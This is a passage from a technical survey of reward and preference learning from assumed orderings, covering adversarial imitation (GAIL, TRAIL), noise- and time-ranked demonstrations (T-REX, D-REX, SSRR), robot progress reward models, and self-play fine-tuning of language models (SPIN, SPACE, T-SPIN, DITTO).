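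Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using expert policies trained on each task's true objective. On most of the harder tasks, which involve simulated bodies with several joints, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of recordings they tried, while direct imitation of the expert's actions stayed below about 60%. GAIL needed few recordings but a lot of practice, roughly as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true objective.

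When the policy matches the expert exactly, the labels are unrelated to behaviour and the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In theory this is harmless, because a constant reward does not favour any change to the policy. In these tasks the discriminator received only a short list of positions and speeds. Camera images give it far more information, and researchers had problems when they used them.

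### Successful attempts labelled as failures

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trace one problem to labelling the policy's behaviour as failure. This label is reasonable early in training, but later the behaviour includes successes, which the discriminator must still distinguish from the expert's.

If wrong labels were the only problem, success would still score higher than failure. Suppose half of the policy's behaviour is successful and looks exactly like the expert's, while the other half is failure that the expert never shows. The best GAIL discriminator gives successful behaviour a score of 2/3 and failures a score of 0, so the policy is still rewarded for succeeding. But if some detail, such as the lighting, separates the policy's successes from the expert's, the discriminator can use it to reduce the loss further, and the policy's successes then score close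 to 0 as well.

Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's behaviour as *unlabelled*, a mixture of successes and failures in unknown positions. The developer assumes only that a share $\eta$ of it is successful. The discriminator, which here sees only the situation $s$, then minimizes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-\log D(s)\big] + \max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D(s))\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-\log(1-D(s))\big]\Big)$$

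The first part trains the discriminator to give the expert's successes high scores. Inside the brackets, the first term is the loss from treating all of the policy's behaviour as failure. The second term subtracts the share of that loss due to the policy's successes, estimated from the expert's successes. The difference estimates the loss on the policy's real failures. The true loss can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign that the discriminator has started rejecting successes too, and the algorithm then trains this part in the opposite direction. In the example above, with $\eta = 0.5$, the ideal discriminator scores successes 1 and failures 0.

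They tested this on a simulated walking figure and robot arm. They used 50 recordings for walking, 50 for lifting an object and 200 for stacking blocks. Walking was easy for every method. In the lifting task, plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and learned nothing. GAIL with randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images learned, but the corrected version learned faster and came close to the expert. In the stacking task, the GAIL discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better at its peak, though it fell short of the best possible performance.

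Xu and Denil tested the discriminators on expert recordings of the lifting task that they had kept out of training. The GAIL discriminator continued to accept its training recordings as successes but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones, because it had memorized particular recordings. The corrected discriminator accepted 100% of both.

The correction depends on a good value of $\eta$. The discriminator treats everything as failure if the value is too low and as success if it is too high. Xu and Denil tuned $\eta$ for each task, settling on 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Tuning requires a measure of success, which a developer who relies on source labels may not have. The true share also rises as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed. In the later, published version of the paper, they acknowledge that overfitting remains and that performance on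 the robot tasks eventually declines.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later applied the correction to stored robot data, with $\eta = 0.5$ throughout, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) used it to select training data for agents that pursue different goals. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applied the idea to language models, treating the teacher's answer as good and the student's answers as initially unlabelled.

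A cruder remedy is to stop the agent before it succeeds. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) restarts an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps the agent's data similar to an early policy's even after the agent improves. Successful behaviour rarely appears in that data, so the discriminator can treat such behaviour as a sign of the expert.

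### Discriminators that learn irrelevant details

Early stopping was not enough when the images contained other differences between expert and agent. Żołna and colleagues used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to lift a red block. The agent earned one point for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200. With early stopping, GAIL scored about 165, but its score fell to about 30 when the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task.

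The discriminator had memorized the block positions at the start of the 100 demonstrations, so any other arrangement identified the agent, whatever the arm did. To check this explanation, the researchers started the agent's training attempts from the same arrangements as the demonstrations. Block positions then no longer revealed the source, and GAIL performed much better. The researchers point out that generic methods for preventing overfitting can't solve this problem, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to judge the lifting.

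Their solution, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each attempt, before either the expert or the agent has done anything useful, so any difference between their images must be irrelevant. The training objective penalizes the discriminator whenever it can tell these early frames apart at least half the time. TRAIL reached about 180 points with the extra blocks and 155 without them. It also learned to lift the block when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different color from the agent's, a change that made GAIL with early stopping worse.

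TRAIL still needed randomly altered images. Without them, it scored only about 10 points with the extra blocks. It also requires the developer to know which part of the data contains no sign of skill. Performance declined gradually when the researchers used more than the first 20 frames, presumably because later frames already show the expert doing the task.

Żołna and colleagues also tested how well agents learn when the reward depends only on the data source. They gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0, as a perfect detector of irrelevant differences would. On the simple lifting task, agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score. They could learn because their training memory included the expert's frames with their rewards. They made no progress on the version with extra blocks.

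Very small visual differences can matter. When Ibarz and colleagues covered the score slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own frames, the agents' scores dropped to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. The policy itself had become sensitive to the difference. In *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the agent performed the same movement in front of different video backgrounds. A standard discriminator assigned a near-zero probability that the agent's behaviour was the expert's, which left the agent almost nothing to learn from. After the researchers separated the moving body from the background, the probability was close to 0.5.

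A probability near 0.5 doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports on GAIL for Klask, a table game in which players move a peg to hit a ball. Training was stable, and the discriminator identified the source only 55 to 60% of the time, but the agent played badly. Probing showed that the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance between peg and ball grew. It had learned that experts stay near the ball, which is useful but far from enough to win. The researchers suspect that it also relied on the size of the movements. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from a teacher policy's recorded movements, also notes that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge.

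### Labels from human takeovers

Several recent robotics methods apply the expert-over-policy label only when an operator watching the robot decides that the policy needs help and takes over. *OHP-RL* (2026) labels the operator's action as chosen and the action the policy proposed in the same situation as rejected. These labels can be used even when the policy is well trained, because they don't imply that the expert is better everywhere.

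In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of label on a real robot arm that plugs in connectors such as USB and Ethernet. For each stretch of ten steps under human control, they had the policy generate its own ten steps and labeled the human's as better. Unlike the Atari clips, the two sequences in each pair start from the same situation. They trained a Bradley-Terry model on these pairs and used its score to steer the policy's actions without changing the policy. The success rate rose from 69% to 90.5%, with 200 trials per method.

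Training the policy to imitate the operator's corrections, without any comparison, produced most of that gain. The policy succeeded in 84.5% of 200 trials, which is 12 fewer successes, a difference that chance could explain. A human operator's movements may also differ from the policy's in style, so Tang and colleagues built the model to score each step separately, which should make it harder to recognize the operator by the overall shape of a movement.

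The policy's ten steps never ran on the robot, so nobody knows whether they would have failed. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) addresses part of this uncertainty. Its system keeps recording the policy's predictions during a takeover and discards the pair if the operator accepts the prediction when handing back control.

The timing of takeovers can also make labels wrong. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) marks a fixed number of the policy's actions before each takeover as undesirable. If the operator reacts quickly, some of these actions may have been harmless. Operators can also be slow. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) studies experts who step in only after the errors are serious enough to pass a threshold. The original mistake may then fall before the window, where the rule gives it the same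 label as the expert's demonstrations.

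## Rankings made from training time or added noise

The methods in the previous section need a demonstrator who is better than the agent. Without one, a developer can still get behaviour of varying quality from a single agent by recording it at different points in its training or by adding different amounts of noise to its actions. The developer then assumes that behaviour from later in training, or with less noise, is better.

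### Later training over earlier training

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. T-REX cuts short clips from at most a few dozen trajectories ranked from worst to best. It trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of clips, labelling the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as chosen. A new agent then trains on the predicted reward. The reward model is meant to learn what improves between the worst trajectory and the best, and to give even higher scores to behaviour that goes further in the same direction.

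Most of the experiments based the ranking on the true scores, but one based it on training time alone. The researchers trained agents to run forward in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using three bodies: HalfCheetah (two legs), Hopper (one leg) and Ant (four legs). They saved 100 checkpoints of each agent, recorded one trajectory from each checkpoint and kept only the worst few. The table shows how far the new agents travelled.

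| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
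| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking by training time worked about as well as ranking by score, and it beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the true ranking also failed to beat the best demonstration, so wrong labels can't be the main reason for the failure.

A learning agent doesn't improve steadily, so some of the time-based labels must have been wrong. To see how many errors T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues took the true ranking for Hopper and randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. But swaps between neighbours mostly affect trajectories of similar quality. An agent whose performance collapses halfway through training would produce more serious errors, because many of its later trajectories would be much worse than its earlier ones.

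### Less noise over more noise

D-REX, or disturbance-based reward extrapolation, needs neither a ranking nor a record of the demonstrator's training. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, make the ranking themselves by damaging an imitation of the demonstrator, much as developers of language models sometimes worsen a text on purpose to get a rejected response. The algorithm has five steps:

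1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. The researchers used one trajectory of 1,000 steps for each MuJoCo task and ten games for each Atari game.
2. Run the copy with noise. At each step it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own action otherwise. In MuJoCo there were 20 noise levels with five trajectories each, and in Atari five levels, from 2% to 100%, with 20 trajectories each.
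3. Mark every trajectory as better than every trajectory with more noise.
4. Train a reward model on clips from these pairs, as in T-REX.
5. Train a new agent on the predicted reward.

In MuJoCo, the researchers discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because too many of those labels were wrong. In Atari, they added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, the reward model often gave a small reward just for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen, where they kept receiving it. The researchers concede that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

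Their argument for the noise ordering counts mistakes. Suppose there are $|A|$ possible actions, one of them best, and the copy picks the best one with probability $\beta$ in every situation. With noise $\epsilon$, the probability of a wrong action is

$$p(\epsilon) = (1-\beta)(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\right)$$

The copy's error rate rises with the noise level $\epsilon$ only if $\beta$, its probability of picking the best action without noise, is greater than $1/|A|$, the probability of picking it at random. With many possible actions and $\beta = 0.8$, the copy errs on 20% of steps without noise, on 60% when half its actions are random, and on nearly all steps when every action is random. If the copy does worse than chance, noise reduces its errors and the ranking is backwards.

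Some mistakes lower the score far more than others, so a count of mistakes can't stand in for the score. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured scores in two MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games. The average score fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. This supports the ordering only on average, but D-REX applies it to every pair.

### Beating the demonstrator

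Unlike adversarial imitation, D-REX can in principle outperform the demonstrator, because its reward model learns from a whole series of quality levels and may extrapolate beyond the best. Brown and colleagues prove that the new agent will outperform the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total of the true reward, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just below one. The left side is the gap between the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. On the right, $\|e\|_\infty$ is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. The proof assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. For each feature, the new agent and the best policy have different discounted totals, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the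 largest of these differences.

So the demonstrator has to be bad enough, and the learned reward accurate enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in the worst situation requires a gap of more than 2 points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a developer can't check it without knowing the true reward. It applies to rewards learned by any method, so noise rankings help only if they make the error small, including in situations that no demonstration reaches.

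The table compares D-REX with the best demonstration and with the imitating policy from step 1. The last column shows the results of a control for the Atari games, an agent that received one point for every step it stayed in the game.

| Task | Best demonstration | Imitation | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
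| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, but these results come from the best of three training runs, and the Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The control, which was rewarded for survival, also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so a survival reward explains much of the gain in those games. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX because an agent can survive there indefinitely by doing nothing, and the control scored almost zero.

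Survival may also explain part of the Hopper result. In the standard version of the task, an attempt ends when the body falls over. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that the total reward is then almost proportional to the attempt's length, so any constant positive reward would appear nearly perfect. In their own tests, they let attempts continue after a fall.

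### The size of the drop

Chen and colleagues' main objection to D-REX is that a ranking records which of two noise levels is higher but not how much performance is lost between them. They consider three trajectories with increasing noise and total predicted rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the only part of the loss that depends on $r_2$ is

$$-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log\sigma(r_2 - r_3)$$

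which is smallest at $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$. The middle trajectory lands halfway between the other two whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

This proof assumes each trajectory's score can take any value, but a reward model has to score similar behaviour similarly. About 60% of 50-step clips made with 1% noise contain no random action ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The reward model can't reliably distinguish these clips from clean ones, so their scores should stay close. The proof therefore probably overstates the problem for a real network.

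The measurements are more convincing. Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. Performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep drop at a noise level that depended on the task and the agent. A curve of the form

$$f(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and the other four letters are fitted constants, explained 99.6% of the variation on average. The relationship implied by D-REX explained 81.2%.

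Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), replaces the pairwise labels with numbers. It first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function, on the demonstrations. This gives a rough reward and a policy. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward and fits the S-shaped curve to the scores. Finally, it trains a new reward model $R_\theta$ to make the total reward of each trajectory match the curve:

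$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t) - f(\eta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The rough reward is unreliable for behaviour unlike the AIRL policy's own, so the researchers also trained a version called Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to that policy during AIRL training. The next table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones.

| Task | D-REX, noise added to an imitating policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL data | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL data |
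|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The better data accounts for most of the improvement in Hopper, and the change from ranking to regression accounts for the improvement in Ant. Agents trained on the SSRR reward scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers picked the best of five reward models by comparing them with the true reward, which a developer without that reward couldn't do. They also taught a robot arm a table tennis topspin stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm returned the ball on 75% of attempts, and its successful strokes were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, with 40% more topspin.

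SSRR still relies on noise to produce the bad behaviour. A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), names two drawbacks of this. How much the noise harms performance depends on whether it happens to occur at a critical moment, and random actions produce only some of the ways to do a task badly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

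### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Even a perfect noise ordering might not be enough. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated trajectories as D-REX does, by adding six levels of noise to a policy. But they started from an expert and labelled each pair with the true reward, so their labels were correct. They trained reward models on 52,326 pairs and tested them on pairs from other trajectories made in the same way. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one. The three tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and two in which a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

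| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so poor optimization doesn't explain the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. Negative distances therefore scored even higher, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. The test pairs contained hardly any such movements, so they couldn't reveal the error.

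Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to find what made the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The more of them they removed in Reacher, such as joint speeds, the better the policy became.
- **Wrong labels.** Simulated annotators who mislabelled less than 3% of pairs caused large drops in performance, while test accuracy stayed high. More data of this kind appeared to make the policies worse.
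- **Missing information.** When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success in feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.
- **Complicated goals.** Scratching depends on contact, movement and force together. The reward model learned it much better when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

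A larger reward model didn't reliably help. Neither did a penalty for leaving the range of the training data, or 50 rounds of new comparisons that included the agent's latest behaviour. Trajectories from training checkpoints, as in T-REX, gave similar or worse results in Reacher.

T-REX tolerated 15% wrong pairs in Hopper, and the apparent conflict with these results is probably due to the different tasks. When Tien and colleagues tried HalfCheetah, the reward models trained on the two larger datasets were roughly right. They attribute this to the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. The running tasks used to test T-REX, D-REX and SSRR may therefore be unusually easy.

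### Later video frames as better

Recent robot reward models use the order of frames within a single attempt, assuming that later frames in a video of a successful demonstration show more progress than earlier ones. Most build on large pretrained models that process images and text, so one reward model can serve many tasks. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns rewards from the time between frames, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) sorts frames into eleven levels of normalized time.

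*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos from people and 21 types of robot. In an expert video of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the progress label $t/T$, so frame 50 of 200 is labelled 25%. This rule doesn't suit failed attempts, in which progress may rise and fall, so the model also learns from three kinds of preference pair that need no new human comparisons. It ranks a successful video above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one of another task, and a video played forwards above one that is partly or wholly rewound. Every clip has eight frames, so length can't reveal the label. The researchers report that Robometer distinguished successful from suboptimal attempts 32% better than earlier reward models.

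Elapsed time can be a poor measure of progress even in attempts that eventually succeed. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot that loses a screw during an assembly task. For 19 seconds it picks up the drill, moves it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. None of this restores the lost progress, so the robot stays at six of nine subtasks, but a label based on time would keep rising. *TimeRewarder* acknowledges that tasks with frequent back-and-forth movements are also a problem for time-based labels.

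*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how reward models handle such cases, using 1,117 annotated videos of real robots controlled by learned policies. The labels record which parts of the task are complete at each moment, so labelled progress falls when the robot undoes a part. Progress fell at least once in more than half of the attempts, so steady progress is a poor assumption outside successful demonstrations.

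None of the 27 evaluators reliably detected these falls. Robometer recognized 87% of the rises in progress but only 26% of the falls. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in order, found only 24% of the falls, though 74% of those it reported were real. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the shelf, and two of nine evaluators gave a higher score at the end than before the accident. Many researchers test reward models by checking whether scores rise through successful videos, but a score based only on elapsed time would pass that test.

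Liang and colleagues note that rewound videos are an imperfect substitute for real setbacks, because they show motion in reverse, while a dropped object falls forwards in time. An object put in the wrong place is even harder to detect, because the grasp, movement and release all look like those of a successful attempt.

Comparing whole attempts works better. For the three strongest evaluators, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice was right in fewer than half. Developers can therefore rely on these models more for selecting good recordings than for rewarding a robot at every step.

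Some newer methods add information about setbacks to the time labels. *Event2Reward* (2026) also trains its model on relations between moments in the same attempt, and to predict whether progress is rising, stable or falling. *Grana* holds the target constant until the robot starts to recover. These labels take more work to make than timestamps, because a person or a model has to notice the setback, such as a missing screw.

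## Training methods that prefer human-written text to model-written text

Developers of language models can turn every example in an SFT dataset into a preference pair. The dataset already holds a good answer to each prompt, and the model in training can write a second one in seconds. The developer marks the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected, so there is rarely any need to use noise or old checkpoints to produce a worse answer. The usual justification is that people wrote the dataset's answers, so these must be better than the model's.

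### Self-play fine-tuning

The best-known method of this kind is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from the 2024 paper of that name by Chen and colleagues. It starts from a model that has already gone through SFT and repeats three steps:

1. The current model answers each prompt in the SFT dataset.
2. The developer pairs these answers with the dataset's own and marks the dataset's as chosen.
3. The model trains on the pairs, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

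The loss for round $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the dataset's answer, $y'$ is the model's own, $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round, and $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$ in DPO. This is the DPO loss, except that the reference model changes every round to the model that wrote the latest rejected answers.

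Chen and colleagues prove that $\pi_t$ already minimizes the loss if it gives every answer the same probability as the dataset's source does, and that otherwise training can still reduce the loss for some $\lambda$. When the probabilities match, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the difference in the large brackets averages zero for any new model. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss can't fall below $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.69, which is the loss the unchanged model already has. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset therefore limits how well the model can perform.

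The SPIN experiments started from Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, the dataset used for that fine-tuning. Over four rounds, the average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points gained in the first round and 1.32 in the second. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Two further passes of SFT over all 200,000 examples added no more than a point on the leaderboard. One round of SPIN roughly matched DPO training on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and two rounds beat it.

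### Who wrote the "human" answers

Chen and colleagues call the dataset's answers human throughout their theory. But they report that the UltraChat dataset used in their experiments contains 1.4 million dialogues generated through OpenAI's Turbo API, which gives access to the models behind ChatGPT. Their experiments therefore preferred one model's answers over another's, on the assumption that the stronger proprietary model's answers were better.

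SPIN's results show that a small model can learn more from ChatGPT's answers when it also trains against its own, but they are not evidence for preferring human text. The paper presents SPIN as a way to do without a more advanced model such as GPT-4, but in these experiments a more advanced model wrote every chosen answer. The comparison with DPO was between using OpenAI's models to write answers and using them to judge answers.

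In one example from the paper, Zephyr-7B was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. It gave precise percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect it invented. The chosen answer began by saying that it had no access to current data, a phrase typical of a chatbot. After one round of SPIN, the model dropped the percentages and opened with a similar disclaimer, so it had picked up both a useful habit and a verbal mannerism from the source.

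Most later work on SPIN uses the same dataset and also calls the answers human or expert, so the same caution applies to it.

### Why the scores stop rising

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, reported that SPIN's performance is unstable. They also noticed that, from the second round on, its official code takes rejected answers in equal parts from the two previous models, while the published algorithm uses only the latest one. To test whether this matters, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a variant of SPIN that also keeps the model close to its starting point. Over three rounds, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 to 47.60 with rejected answers from two previous models, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 with answers from one.

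*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall in scores to the SPIN loss itself. If the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel and the loss is the same for every model, so it can't guide training. This is strictly true only when both answers in a pair are the same text. Two sources with the same distribution can still give different answers to a prompt, and then, by the convexity argument, the loss has a single best model, which is the current one. A 7-billion-parameter model is also unlikely to have matched ChatGPT after three rounds, when the scores began to fall.

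The formula for DPO's target suggests another cause. In SPIN, source A is the dataset, the current model is both source B and the reference model, and $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$. Let $d_t(y)$ be the gap $\log \pi_t(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. After an ideal round, and up to a constant for each prompt, the gap becomes

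$$d_{t+1}(y) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) d_t(y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the gap closes in one round, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ it keeps its size and changes sign. For example, if the dataset's answers are correct 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%, one ideal round takes the model to 94% and the next returns it to 50%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ every round makes the gap nine times larger. Real training stops far short of the ideal, which limits the overshoot. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ as the model approaches the data.

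SPACE replaces the comparison between two answers with a separate classification of each. With $s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ and equal numbers of dataset answers and model answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_\theta(x,y)) + \log\sigma(-s_\theta(x,y'))\big]$$

This is the discriminator loss from the original generative adversarial networks. It has no $\lambda$, and its optimum is exactly $p_{\text{data}}$, so an ideal round doesn't overshoot. It also prevents a side effect that Wang and colleagues measured in SPIN. SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and during training both scores fell, with the rejected answer's score falling faster. The model therefore became less likely to write the dataset's answers even as it learned to score them above the rejected ones. Under SPACE, the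 probability of the dataset's answers rose.

T-SPIN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a second assumed ordering. It ranks the dataset's answer above the current model's, and the current model's above an answer $y_0$ from the model before any self-play. With the researchers' settings, and leaving out the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y) - \log\pi_\theta(y')\big) - 0.1\,\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y') - \log\pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

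The second term ranks answers by training time, and it still guides the model when $y$ and $y'$ become hard to tell apart. T-SPIN also drops the reference model and compares probabilities directly. In SPIN, nearly half of the training answers that Wang and colleagues examined had the higher score but the lower probability.

The table shows average scores over ten tests. The two teams used different tests, so only rows for the same starting model are comparable.

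| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Both successors improved steadily, while SPIN peaked in the third round. Without the term that ranks by training time, T-SPIN ended at 41.79, so this term accounts for more than half of T-SPIN's lead over SPIN.

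Ordinary SFT is a stronger baseline here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. SFT on the same 50,000 examples brought Zephyr-7B to 40.65, about where SPIN finished, and SFT on all 200,000 brought it to 42.01. Almost nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain also comes from two of the ten tests: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions about their form. The IFEval score rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr-7B was built from, started at 23.63 on IFEval in the SPACE experiments, so part of T-SPIN's gain may come from recovering an ability that Zephyr-7B had lost or that the test format had hidden.

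### Learning one person's style from a few examples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method for training a model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples of that person's writing. DITTO begins with brief SFT on the examples, which produces a model $\pi_0$. This model writes several texts for each prompt, DPO trains it on pairs of texts, and the process repeats with the updated model. The preferred text in each pair is the one that ranks higher in an assumed ordering, which puts the person's own texts first, then those of the latest model, then those of each earlier model in turn, with the texts from $\pi_0$ last.

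In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the latest model's, 20% compare it with an earlier model's, and 10% compare a later model's text with an earlier one's. Shaikh and colleagues say that a checkpoint is not guaranteed to improve on the previous one. The win rate fell by 3.4% in the second round, then rose, and fell again after more than six rounds.

The DITTO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 20 authors, with seven training texts from each. Half the authors came from CMCC, a collection of emails and blog posts, and half from CCAT, a collection of news articles. Given a real text by an author, GPT-4 picked which of two generated texts was more like it. In a separate study, 16 people supplied four emails each and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won.

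| Method | CMCC | CCAT | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
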